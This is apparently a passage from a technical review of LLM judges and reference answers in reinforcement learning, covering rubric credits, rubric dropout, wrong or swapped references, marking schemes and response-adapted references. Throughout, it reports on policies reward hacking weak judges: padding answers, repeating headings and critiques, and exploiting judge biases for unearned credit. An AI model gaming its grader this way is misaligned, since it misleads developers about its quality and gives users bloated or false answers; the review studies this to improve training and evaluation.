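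Every 25 training steps, the researchers had a panel of three frontier models check the criteria for which the policy had just begun to receive credit. A credit counted as incorrect if all three rejected it. Under the weak judge, the share of incorrect credits rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise under the weak judge.

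The effect also appeared on HealthBench. With the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong judge, the score reached 31.6%.

The two judges made similar errors, but the weak one made about seven times as many. In about a third of these errors, the judge gave full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion. In another third, it gave credit for something the answer didn't say. In the rest, it accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the exact claim. A judge that compares an answer with a whole reference could make all of these mistakes, but this experiment didn't test that.

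Replacing the weak judge therefore removed most of the incorrect credits and cut the loss of overall quality by more than half, but training still made the answers worse than the original model's. The panel rated answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge, this time without the rubric.

| Panel's rating, from 1 to 7 | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
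| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained policy's answers had become 2.8 times as long, compared with 4.1 times under the weak judge.

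Mahmoud and colleagues link this to the rubrics, which put about 90% of their weight on criteria that an answer meets by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a stylistic feature. Less than 9% was on being correct or leaving things out. A rubric can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it could be false or bloated. The reference behind the rubric shows how long a good answer is and what it omits, but turning it into a list of things to include loses that information.

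The fall in factual correctness may not mean that the policy became less reliable per claim. The panel's instructions tied this rating to the number of false claims, so a longer answer would score lower even if the share of false claims stayed the same. The researchers found that answers meeting more of the inclusion criteria contained more claims and more false ones, but the share of false claims hardly changed. Because the policy made more claims, it still gave patients more false ones to act on. The panel members were all language models, and they were also explicitly instructed to penalize padding.

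### Dropping criteria and stopping early

A policy learns a shortcut faster if the same criterion rewards it at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore left out a random part of the rubric at each training step. The judge scored all answers to a prompt on the same reduced rubric, so their scores remained comparable. GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded the policy on two separate benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science.

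| Training of the 8-billion-parameter policy | Highest Claude score | Average Claude score, steps 400 to 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine, about half the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, about half the criteria dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

The largest gains in late training were 7 points in science and 3 points in medicine, where the policy was smaller. Dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best, and dropping 60% was slightly worse than dropping none. Dropping criteria slowed the decline in scores but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 with the full rubric. Late in the full-rubric science run, every answer reached the maximum length, and the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

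Stopping training at the peak would have helped more than dropping criteria. The best checkpoint with the full medical rubric scored 31.2%, higher than the late-training average with dropout. But the training judge's score keeps rising past the peak, so a developer can't use it to decide when to stop. One option is to run a stronger judge at intervals.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer measures the probability that the same policy assigns to those answers without the rubric. Under the weak judge, this probability stopped rising, and it peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak in all four main runs.

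Dropout has no direct equivalent when the judge compares answers with one whole reference, because there are no separate criteria to leave out. A developer could rotate among several references for the same prompt, so that no single layout or wording earned credit every time. Yang and colleagues did not test this.

### Likeness to the reference

Once a judge compares every answer with a reference, similarity to the reference may become a surface feature. An answer can resemble the reference in length, layout and vocabulary while its content is wrong or incomplete.

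The risk of exploitation is clearest when the reward is similarity to the reference. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), researchers trained a model to judge answers and write critiques of them. At first, the more points from a human critique the model made, the higher its reward. The model wrote too many critiques, which raised its reward but lowered its benchmark scores. The researchers then also penalized unmatched points. This worked for longer, but late in training the model repeated identical critiques, and its reward for similarity rose while its reward for correct verdicts fell. In response, the researchers made the similarity check look for repetition first.

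Likeness can also be a useful reward if the formula limits what a policy gains by overdoing it. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, rewarded a policy for using key terms from a reference in the same order, and for matching properties such as its length and formatting. For each key point, the content score is

length of the longest common sequence of key terms ÷ length of the longer of the two sequences.

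If the reference has four key terms, an answer that uses all four in order scores 4/4. If the answer repeats them all once, its sequence has eight terms and the score falls to 4/8.

A Qwen2.5-7B policy trained this way scored 54.9 on Arena-Hard, compared with 53.5 for a policy trained on a reward model and 44.1 for one trained on BLEU. On IFEval, where programs check whether an answer follows instructions, the scores were 47.8, 43.2 and 39.5. Jiang and colleagues explicitly rewarded style, and the policy still improved on IFEval, where polish can't affect the score much. We couldn't tell from benchmarks like these whether the policy had also learned to put the right terms into false sentences, which the formula would reward.

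The evidence is less direct for an LLM judge that reads the reference and forms an overall view. The incorrect credits for a related idea or the right topic suggest that a judge can mistake shared vocabulary for shared content. An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that a policy might learn to exploit this quickly. For each bias they had planted in the judge, they checked whether the rewarded feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones during the first 60 training steps. On HealthBench, when features were about equally common in both, policies began to exploit them by steps 68 and 91. When a feature was much rarer in successful answers, exploitation didn't begin until step 460. Likeness to a good reference is usually more common in successful answers, so it should be among the features a policy finds early. This is an inference, because likeness was not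 one of the planted biases.

The direction of the effect probably depends on the judge's criteria. If a judge rewards coverage of the reference and ignores additions, answers should grow longer than the reference, as the dialogue policies' monologues did. If a judge penalizes additions, as RefEval and RefMatch do, answers should settle near the reference's length and may copy its layout. A direct test would train two policies against references with the same content, one set written in plain prose and the other in bulleted lists, and compare the layout of their answers.

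## What makes a reference good enough, and whether the judge follows it

A reference is good enough for grading if it meets three conditions. It must be correct, it must contain something the judge doesn't know or wouldn't work out while grading, and answers that depart from it must usually be worse than answers that agree with it. A judge can still ignore a reference that meets all three, in which case premise 3 fails.

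*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a judge lacks the answer and when the reference is wrong. Most of the questions came from business and finance. In one, Abigail leases telephones for two years from April 1, 2023. She pays $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year, and the question asks how the lease affects her accounts for 2023. The expert reference spreads the total of $21,000 evenly, which gives $10,500 a year, and charges nine months of that, $7,875, to 2023. Because she has paid only $3,000 so far, the other $4,875 is an accrued expense. A judge that doesn't know the rule could easily accept a confident answer that the expense is $3,000, but with the reference it only has to compare that figure with $7,875.

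### Questions the judge can't answer

Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked reference answers. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and corrected their references. Six models answered all 200 questions. Each of the 1,200 answers received three human verdicts, and an answer with any mistake counted as incorrect. The researchers left out the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

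Five of the six models then served as judges. In the pairwise test, the judge saw one correct and one incorrect answer and had to pick the correct one. The table shows agreement with the human experts as Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It separates the questions each judge had itself answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

| Judge | Got it right: no reference | Own reference | Expert reference | Got it wrong: no reference | Own reference | Expert reference |
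|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge agreed less with the experts on questions it had itself answered incorrectly, and Phi 4 did no better than chance on them. An expert reference restored most of the lost agreement. This suggests that the judges could understand the answers well enough and mainly lacked the solution, although these questions are presumably harder and their answers may also be harder to grade.

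The judges' own references helped all five judges on questions they could answer and none on the others. This fits the earlier point that a self-written reference can't supply missing knowledge. When the judges graded single answers, their own references had a less consistent effect, but expert references again gave the highest agreement for every judge.

These judges date from 2024, and current models would answer many more of the questions correctly. Fewer questions would then fall in the right half of the table, so a developer would gain less from each reference. Some gain would remain, because expert references also raised agreement on questions the judges had answered correctly. Shi and colleagues also found that human-written references improved judges as strong as GPT-4o.

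### Wrong and unrelated references

Krumdick and colleagues also varied the reference while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. They compared five conditions on the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, and combined the results of all five judges.

| Reference shown to the judge | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o, confirmed correct by people | 0.61 |
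| Written for a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Expert reference with an error put in | 0.21 |

A reference for a different question made no clear difference, given the margin of 0.06 to 0.08 on each figure. This is the stricter test of premise 2 suggested earlier, and it indicates that the benefit comes from the reference's content.

GPT-4o's confirmed references came close to the experts' own, and the margins overlap. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that people can check model-written references instead of writing them from scratch. That saves work only on questions the model can answer. The comparison left out the questions GPT-4o got wrong, where the checkers would have had no correct answer to confirm.

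The wrong references were expert answers that people had edited to reach a different result in the same style. Using them was worse than using no reference. The judges mostly erred by rejecting correct answers, and the false-positive rate stayed low. The experiment did not include training, but in training these rejections would deny the policy its reward for correct answers. If the judge rejected every answer in a group, GRPO would provide no learning signal from that prompt. It would be worse if the policy made the same mistake as the reference, because only the mistaken answers would earn a reward. Shared mistakes seem more likely when a model wrote the reference, especially a model related to the policy.

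Errors are fairly common in references that nobody has checked. GPT-4 wrote the references that MT-Bench supplied for its 40 mathematics and reasoning questions, and 15 of those references were faulty. Some gave a wrong answer, and others reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. A current model would make far fewer mistakes on those questions, but developers now need references for harder ones.

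On average, the judges also accepted wrong answers more often when they had written those answers themselves. The gap was particularly large when they had no reference or had written the reference themselves, and an expert reference narrowed it. This supports Shi and colleagues' training setup, in which the policy judged its own answers but a different model wrote the references.

### When the reference contradicts the judge

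The edited references give some evidence on premise 3. A judge that followed them completely would have rejected nearly every answer, and its agreement with the experts would have been about 0. Agreement was actually 0.21, so the judges sometimes accepted correct answers that contradicted the reference. Most of these verdicts were errors, such as claiming that the answer matched the reference when it didn't. In other cases, the judge correctly identified the reference as wrong and overruled it.

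Lee and colleagues tested such conflicts directly in a swapped-reference experiment, which gave the judge two kinds of wrong reference for short factual questions from four datasets. A random swap used another answer of the same type. For a question about a goalkeeper, the correct answer, Gianluigi Buffon, might be replaced with Joyce John II, who has nothing to do with football. A plausible swap used a believable error, such as the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann. In both cases, the judge had to accept the answer that matched the wrong reference and reject the true one.

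The drops were largest on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Judge | Random swap: correct reference | Random swap: wrong reference | Plausible swap: correct reference | Plausible swap: wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
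| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

When a wrong reference replaces the correct one, a judge that graded only by what it learned in training would score about 0%. It would reject the answer that matches the wrong reference and accept the true one, and both grades would count as errors. A judge that rejected both answers would score 50%. Several judges scored close to 50% after random swaps, and their most severe errors were on answers that matched the wrong reference. They seem to have accepted an answer only if it was true and also matched the reference. That rule is sensible outside the experiment, where a reference naming Joyce John II as a goalkeeper would be a mistake in the data.

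Lee and colleagues then took questions the judge had got wrong and replaced the reference with the judge's own wrong answer. This time the judge's accuracy was nearly the same with the swapped reference as with the original, so the earlier failures came from references that conflicted with the judge's own answers, not from trouble with the task. The result is also encouraging, because the judge followed correct references that contradicted its answer about as well as references that repeated it. In Krumdick and colleagues' table, judges with expert references likewise agreed well with the experts on questions the judges had got wrong.

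Premise 3 is therefore more plausible than the random swaps suggest. Judges resisted references that were false, and resisted most where their own knowledge was likely to be reliable. The drop was larger when the swapped-in name was famous, such as Elizabeth II, than when it was obscure, and larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. The remaining danger is that a judge relies on a false belief, such as a popular misconception, and marks down an answer that a correct reference supports. The swaps don't show how often this happens.

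Better prompts helped only partly. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o lost 48.7 points on SciQ after random swaps. A more direct instruction to follow the reference reduced that loss to 34.1. Asking GPT-4o to reason before its verdict increased the loss after random swaps to 66.2 points, but reduced the loss after plausible swaps from 22.0 to 17.8. Reasoning apparently gave GPT-4o more opportunity to reject an absurd reference.

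Choosing a different judge helped more. Size alone made no consistent difference, but the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost far less than the ordinary one. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. Lee and colleagues describe the failure as a fundamental limitation of LLM judges, but their GPT-5 results don't support that for strong models. The failure remains a concern for the small, cheap judges that developers prefer in training because training requires grading so many answers.

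### References with a score attached

Some prompts tell the judge what score the reference deserves, for example 5 out of 5. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* after they added an example of a 4-point answer to a judge's prompt for a financial assistant and the scores of unrelated answers shifted. In their experiments with five judges, adding a reference with a score of 5 changed between 35% and 49% of the grades.

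The comparison prompt contained no reference, so these changes reflect both the label and the reference itself, and many may be corrections. Listing the score descriptions from 5 to 1 instead of from 1 to 5 also changed between 22% and 46% of grades on the same two datasets. A uniform shift in scores would do no harm in GRPO, but it would matter to a developer who compares scores across prompts or accepts every answer above a fixed score.

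### Why a worked solution needs a marking scheme

When the reference is a single number or name, an answer that differs from it is almost always wrong. But a long worked solution by an expert takes only one of several possible approaches, so a correct answer can look quite different. Suppose the task is to prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n², and the reference uses induction. Another valid proof builds a square of dots by adding one L-shaped border at a time. The two proofs share little beyond their conclusion, so a judge that looks for the reference's steps may call the second one incomplete. A third proof might copy the induction almost word for word but contain a fatal gap, and it would look much more like the reference than the dot proof does.

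Examiners therefore often add a marking scheme, which is a rubric that accompanies the reference solution. It lists the points an answer can earn and may allow for other methods, so the judge can see which departures from the solution matter.

Long expert solutions can also be a problem for small judges. *GPBAM* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) contains 81 German public-law cases with reference solutions that average 7,080 words, or about 14,000 tokens, and cite 52 legal provisions each. Subramanian found that the small judge Kev-4B was 78.0% accurate on pairs with about 4,000 tokens of context but roughly 20 points worse at 8,000, while GPT-5.6 stayed at about 81% up to 64,000. A developer who gives a small judge a full expert solution may therefore lose much of the reference's benefit because the judge handles long texts poorly.

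### Mathematical proofs

The clearest link between expert solutions and style comes from *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025). Without a reference solution or marking scheme, the judge had trouble telling how much progress an incomplete proof had made. It had more trouble when it couldn't fully solve the problem itself, which was true of most of the problems. The researchers read the 20 proofs with the largest score disagreements, all of at least four points. Sixteen of them combined a sophisticated presentation with a fundamental logical error. We can't infer from such extreme cases how often this happens, but they are what premise 1 predicts.

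The same work tested whether it matters which model writes the marking scheme. OpenAI's o3 graded proofs with a reference solution and a scheme written by either Gemini or o3 itself. Its scores were within one point of the experts' on 70.0% of proofs with Gemini's scheme and 70.4% with its own. Its ranking agreed somewhat better with the experts' when it used Gemini's scheme (0.52 versus 0.46, where 1 is perfect). A model can apparently write a usable scheme once it has a solution to work from.

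*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) hid the marking scheme from a set of LLM graders and compared their scores with human scores. Without the scheme, the graders made only slightly larger errors but ranked proofs much less accurately. The drop in ranking accuracy matters more for GRPO training.

The graders' agreement with one another hid part of the problem. On a second set of proofs, the standard was a consensus of LLM graders that had used the scheme. Graders without the scheme agreed more with one another than with this standard, while those with it agreed slightly more with the standard. A developer who checks a judge only against a second model could miss this shift away from the standard. Some small graders also did worse with the scheme, perhaps because it gave them more than they could follow.

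### Law examinations

The Thai bar examination has a gold answer and official marking rules, which score both whether an essay's conclusion matches the gold answer and how good its reasoning is. A correct conclusion with unusable reasoning earns 0 to 1 point out of 10, less than the 2 to 4 points for a wrong conclusion with good reasoning. A judge that only checks the final answer will misgrade many essays, even with the right reference.

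In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 LLM judges graded the same 15 essay answers, given the gold answer and the rules. For three of the LLM judges, the researchers also tried removing either the gold answer or the rules. The table shows how closely the graders in each group agreed with one another, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

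| Graders and what they saw | Agreement within the group |
|---|---|
| Three LLM judges, gold answer and rules | 0.77 |
| Three LLM judges, gold answer only | 0.57 |
| Three LLM judges, rules only | 0.47 |
| Three examiners, gold answer and rules | 0.36 |

The gold answer raised agreement between the judges more than the rules did, but this doesn't show that it made them more accurate, because judges can agree on a wrong grade. Shi and colleagues found that accuracy rose along with agreement, which went from 76.6% to 81.4% when the judges used RefEval, but they could check the verdicts against human ones. Akarajaradwong and colleagues don't report how well the judges matched the examiners without the gold answer. With it, the correlation between a judge's scores and an examiner's averaged 0.63 for these three judges, compared with 0.60 between two examiners. That difference is too small to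 be meaningful with only 15 essays, but the judges were about as close to the examiners as the examiners were to one another.

Three essays account for most of the examiners' disagreement, and on the other 12 their agreement was 0.73. Each of the three reached the right conclusion on one question without naming section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code, which the gold answer treats as decisive. One examiner considered the reasoning unusable and gave 1, 1 and 2 points, while the other two gave between 6 and 8. All three examiners had the same gold answer, and they had written it and the questions themselves. The gold answer showed what was missing but not how much it mattered, and the marking rules didn't cover the case.

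On these three essays, 22 of the 26 judges gave scores in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and none consistently graded as strictly as the strict examiner. A policy trained with almost any of these judges would learn that it can leave out the decisive section and lose few points. If the strict examiner is right, the reference should have prevented this.

Weaker judges also used the gold answer badly. GPT-5.4 Mini often noted that an essay's reasoning was wrong or incomplete, then gave it a high score because its conclusion matched the gold answer's. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote coherent legal comments but gave each of the 15 essays either 3.5 or 7.5 points. Scores that coarse would leave many GRPO groups with no differences to learn from.

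Human marks are a rough standard in law generally. Zubaer and colleagues cite German data in which many markers regraded the same examination answers. The harshest and most generous marks for an answer differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale from 0 to 18. They also cite evidence for breaking the expert's gold answer into criteria. A method called DeCE does this, then checks separately what the response gets right and what it leaves out. Its scores correlated at 0.78 with expert judgments, compared with 0.35 for ordinary pointwise scoring.

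Their own judges, which score each essay against the reference solution, passed a basic test of whether polish alone earns points. A reference solution submitted for its own case scored 100, while an equally polished one submitted for the wrong case scored 0. A judge without a reference would probably also detect that an essay discusses the wrong case, so this test rules out only a very crude preference for style.

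### What references cost

Model-written references can cost almost nothing. Shi and colleagues' 60,000 references cost about $40, or less than a tenth of a cent each. References from a stronger model that reasons first cost more. In Subramanian's test on JudgeBench, grading with a GPT-5.6 reference and a small judge cost $4.47 per 1,000 pairs, nearly all of it for the references. With only two answers per question, this was a third cheaper than having GPT-5.6 judge the pairs directly with reasoning, which cost $6.76, but about five points less accurate.

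The savings are far larger when 16 answers share a reference. In the earlier example of this, the cheap judge cost $0.0051 per prompt, GPT-5.6 with reasoning cost about 16 times as much, and Claude Opus 5.5 cost $0.1308. Claude Haiku 5.5 was the cheapest judge without a reference, at $0.0027, but it picked a correct answer on only 75.7% of the prompts with a single right answer, compared with 90.8% for the cheap judge with a reference.

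References written by experts are far more expensive. Krumdick and colleagues report that each finance question and its reference took about an hour to write, clean and verify. They don't report pay rates, but at an assumed $100 an hour, each reference would cost more than 20,000 times as much as one from GPT-5.6. That hour includes writing the question. At the same pace, 60,000 references would take one person about 30 years.

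A developer can reuse an expert reference to grade every answer the policy writes to the same prompt. If training returned to the prompt ten times with 16 answers each, the $100 would cover 160 judgments at about 63 cents apiece. Direct grading by GPT-5.6 with reasoning costs about half a cent per answer. Commissioning experts therefore makes sense mainly for questions that strong judges still get wrong, and only if the experts can answer them. Existing teaching material is cheaper where it is available. The German law cases came from a university's examination course, with solutions its staff had already written for students.

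## Tasks with many acceptable answers

Even an accurate, well-written reference can mislead a judge on tasks where a good answer could look quite different from it, such as continuing a story, summarizing an article or advising someone on a career. The judge may treat every difference from the reference as a fault, although many differences reflect other good choices.

Differing from the reference is much weaker evidence that an answer is bad when a task has many acceptable answers. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all answers are bad and 95% of the bad ones differ from the reference in content. On a question with a single right answer, perhaps 5% of the good answers also differ, so an answer that differs is bad with probability 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05) = 95%. On a many-answer task, 80% of the good answers might differ, and the probability falls to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 54%, hardly more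 than the initial 50%. A judge that rejected every answer that differed would then reject four out of five good ones.

Good answers to the same task can differ widely. *References Matter* (2025) compares human summaries with other human summaries of the same text, using a version of ROUGE based on the longest sequence of words two texts share in the same order. Average scores in three collections were between 25 and 29 out of 100. Differences in wording affect an LLM judge's scores less than they affect ROUGE scores, but summaries also differ in which facts they include.

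### Translations and stories

Zhang and colleagues tested human-written references on four kinds of text, with GPT-4 and their tuned version of Llama 3.1-8B as judges. Each judge scored one text at a time, and the researchers compared its scores with human ones using Kendall's rank correlation:

(pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs.

The table shows this correlation multiplied by 100.

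| Task | GPT-4, no reference | GPT-4, human reference | Tuned Llama, no reference | Tuned Llama, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 34.6 | 41.5 | 30.8 | 35.8 |
| Summarization | 31.8 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 34.1 |
| Describing data in words | 38.0 | 37.4 | 38.8 | 39.2 |
| Story endings | 23.8 | 17.6 | 25.7 | 8.8 |

References helped both judges on translation, where the original text determines what a good answer must say, but hurt both on story endings. Excluding ties, the Llama judge ranked about 63% of pairs of stories in the same order as people did when it had no reference, but only 54% when it had one. Guessing would give 50%.

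The weaker judge lost the most from a reference here, although weak judges usually gained the most on questions with one right answer. It may have applied the reference more literally than the stronger judge did. The two Llama columns come from separately tuned versions of the model, so differences in training may also explain part of the drop.

Zhang and colleagues propose that a reference helps more when it resembles the answer under evaluation. The tasks with the highest and lowest similarity fit this idea. On a measure of similarity in meaning, human references averaged 65 for translation and 13 for stories. But they averaged 59 for descriptions of data, where they didn't help GPT-4 at all. A likely reason is that the judge already had the data, so the reference added little information.

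### Eleven types of request

*HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted instructions, each with a human-written answer that could serve as a reference, into 11 types. For each of 438 instructions, it paired a response from Llama-3.1-405B with responses from four models, two longer than Llama's and two shorter, so that length alone would not favor either side. Four annotators judged each of the 1,752 pairs without seeing the human answer. The table shows how often the best of four judges, Llama-3.1-70B, agreed with the annotators.

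| Type of request | No reference | Human reference | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a given text | 64.8% | 73.0% | +8.2 |
| Reasoning over numerical data | 66.8% | 73.8% | +7.0 |
| Generation, such as poems | 64.1% | 70.3% | +6.2 |
| Extraction | 69.7% | 75.6% | +5.9 |
| Combining several documents | 63.5% | 66.0% | +2.5 |
| Classification | 66.0% | 68.1% | +2.1 |
| Rewriting | 73.4% | 75.4% | +2.0 |
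| Summarization | 68.0% | 66.9% | −1.1 |
| Brainstorming | 65.3% | 62.5% | −2.8 |
| Questions without a given text | 58.5% | 55.3% | −3.2 |
| Fact checking | 69.0% | 64.0% | −5.0 |

The reference helped most on questions about a given text, which usually have a definite answer, and agreement fell on brainstorming, which has many acceptable answers. The other categories fit this pattern less well. Generation tasks, such as writing a poem about tacos, clearly have many acceptable answers, yet this judge improved by 6.2 points with a reference, while the other three got worse by 0.8 to 3.0 points. Fact checking and questions such as whether tomatoes contain MSG often have definite answers, but the Llama judge got worse on them while GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo improved. On brainstorming, both GPT-4 judges did equally well with and without a reference.

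Each type has about 160 pairs on average, so a change of two or three points could easily be chance. All four judges are also old. HREF is better evidence that the effect varies by task and judge than that brainstorming in particular suffers.

Some of the gains may come from length. Always choosing the shorter response would have matched human preferences on 65.6% of the questions about a given text, slightly more than Llama-3.1-70B did without a reference. A brief human answer could have helped just by making long responses look excessive. Across all types, the reference reduced this judge's preference for longer responses to the point where it chose them 1.4 percentage points more often than shorter ones.

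Human references also led to better agreement than GPT-4 Turbo references for all four judges. Yet when Lyu, Wang and colleagues had the judges compare the human answers with model responses, every judge strongly preferred the model responses. A human answer can therefore be a useful check on two responses even when the judge wouldn't rank it first.

### A correct reference that hid the evidence

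*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* reports the most serious damage. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 310 news summaries in which people had labeled each sentence as correct or wrong. The model had to flag the wrong sentences and was given the news article, a correct human summary of the article as a reference, both, or neither.

| What the judge saw | Wrong sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
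|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 93% | 80% | 54.4% | 0.565 |
| Reference | about 95% | 85% | 53.5% | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 73.9% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference | 93% | 70% | 57.9% | 0.618 |

Precision is the share of flagged sentences that were wrong. Giving the judge the article raised precision by 19.5 points, and adding the reference removed 16.0 of those points (82%). The judge flagged wrong sentences 2.7 times as often as correct ones when it had only the article, but just 1.1 times as often when it had only the reference, so a flag based on the reference alone carried almost no information.

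The researchers' explanation is that a short reference leaves out many true facts from the article. When a summary contains one of these facts, the judge finds no support for it in the reference and reports an error. The judge could have checked the article, but it may have relied on the reference because comparing two short summaries is easier than searching a long text. Balanced accuracy was stable across three runs with both texts (0.618 to 0.627), but the results come from one judge and one collection of summaries.

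This seems to conflict with the results from Zhang and colleagues, whose judges were slightly or clearly better at rating summaries when they had a human reference. But the tasks differed, because their judges also rated fluency, coherence and relevance. One good summary can illustrate these qualities, even though it can't show which other statements about the article are true.

In the same research, a reference raised the judge's balanced accuracy by 0.051 on questions with a single right answer, even when the judge already had the relevant background knowledge. Text matching inflates that figure, so the share of wrong answers caught is a fairer measure. The judge caught 88.2% of wrong answers with only the reference and 85.0% with only the background knowledge. The reference still helped, but by less than the overall accuracy suggests.

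### Making a reference from the answer

Zhang and colleagues designed response-adapted references for tasks where an ordinary reference has too little in common with the answer. To score a single answer, the method works as follows:

1. A language model receives the instruction and the answer, and revises the answer to improve a given quality, such as fluency. If the answer is already good enough, the model returns it unchanged.
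2. The revised text becomes the reference.
3. The judge compares the original answer with the revised one and gives the original a score.

To compare two answers, the method picks one at random to revise into a reference. The reviser sees the other answer and can borrow its strengths, but is told that the other answer isn't necessarily better. The researchers also tried revising both answers into one text, which produced forced combinations that didn't make sense, and revising each answer separately, which favored whichever answer the reference came from.

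In one example, the task was to give the correct word group for "Happy, Joyful". The first answer was "Happy -> Emotions" and the second was "Emotions". People preferred the second. Without a reference, GPT-4 chose the first because it seemed clearer. GPT-4's own answer was that the words are synonyms. With that as the reference, it criticized both answers for not mentioning synonyms and again chose the first. The response-adapted reference was "Emotions", and with it GPT-4 chose the second answer.

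Here the reviser returned the second answer unchanged as the reference, so it had in effect already picked the winner. If it had returned the first answer instead, the judge would probably have picked that one. The method works to the extent that a model is better at improving an answer than at judging it.

| Judge and task | No reference | Human reference | Response-adapted reference |
|---|---|---|---|
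| GPT-4, translation | 34.6 | 41.5 | 40.7 |
| GPT-4, stories | 23.8 | 17.6 | 25.1 |
| Tuned Llama, stories | 25.7 | 8.8 | 26.0 |

On stories, response-adapted references avoided the harm caused by human references, but they were only 1.3 and 0.3 points better than no reference. On AlpacaFarm's general instructions, GPT-4 had judged less accurately with its own answer as the reference, but a response-adapted reference raised its accuracy from 70.9% to 72.9%. A majority vote over three reference-free judgments reached 71.9%, which is one point lower, or about five of the 501 pairs. Where an instruction has one ideal response, as in LLMBar, GPT-4's own answer worked slightly better than a response-adapted reference.

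### Errors that survive the revision

A reference made from an answer may keep the answer's mistakes, which would give the judge less reason to mark them down. One published example comes close to this. The story began with a two-year-old cousin eating an apple. In the ending to be graded, he brought apples from his class, dropped them and "began to throw them back up". People gave this ending 3.8 out of 5. GPT-4 gave it 1, both without a reference and with a human-written one in which the cousin chokes on the apple at a party.

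The reviser kept the odd plot and only smoothed it out, so the boy now tossed the apples around while trying to pick them up. With this text as the reference, GPT-4 gave the original ending a 3. The score moved closer to the human score, but this may be because the new reference was about as weak as the answer. The example also doesn't show that the human reference lowered the score, since GPT-4 gave the same low score without it.

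Zhang and colleagues reply that language models usually keep the good parts of a text and remove the bad ones. They add that a surviving error does no harm, because the reference will be equally close to both answers. But this second argument assumes that the reviser adds whatever the better answer does well. If the reviser starts from the worse answer and changes nothing, the reference will match that answer and favor it. In Krumdick and colleagues' tests, grading with a wrong reference worked worse than grading without one.

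The reviser does fix some errors. In one case, an answer converted 15 °C to 77 °F, and the revision corrected this to 59 °F. On JudgeBench, response-adapted references raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 50.3% to 64.0%. On pairs built from GPQA's science questions, they raised it only from 69.4% to 70.9%, presumably because the reviser couldn't tell which statements needed correcting. With GPT-4o's own answers as references, accuracy on the GPQA pairs was only 60.3%, so revision at least avoided giving the judge a confident wrong solution.

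These tests all used fixed answers, and training would add other difficulties. In GRPO, every answer in a group would need its own reference, which is more work than sharing one. The judge would also grade each answer against a different reference, making scores within the group harder to compare. And if an answer is padded with headings and repetition, its revision may keep them, leaving the judge without a plain example to contrast with the padding. Response-adapted references may therefore sacrifice some protection against rewards for style in order to grade unusual answers more fairly.

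### How many references are enough?

Another option is to collect several references, so that more of the good answers resemble at least one of them. Most evidence on how many to collect comes from automatic metrics rather than LLM judges. Zouhar and Bojar (2024), in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, used English news sentences with several Czech translations each. The metrics agreed better with human ratings as the number of references grew, but three references brought much of the benefit, and going beyond seven made almost no difference.

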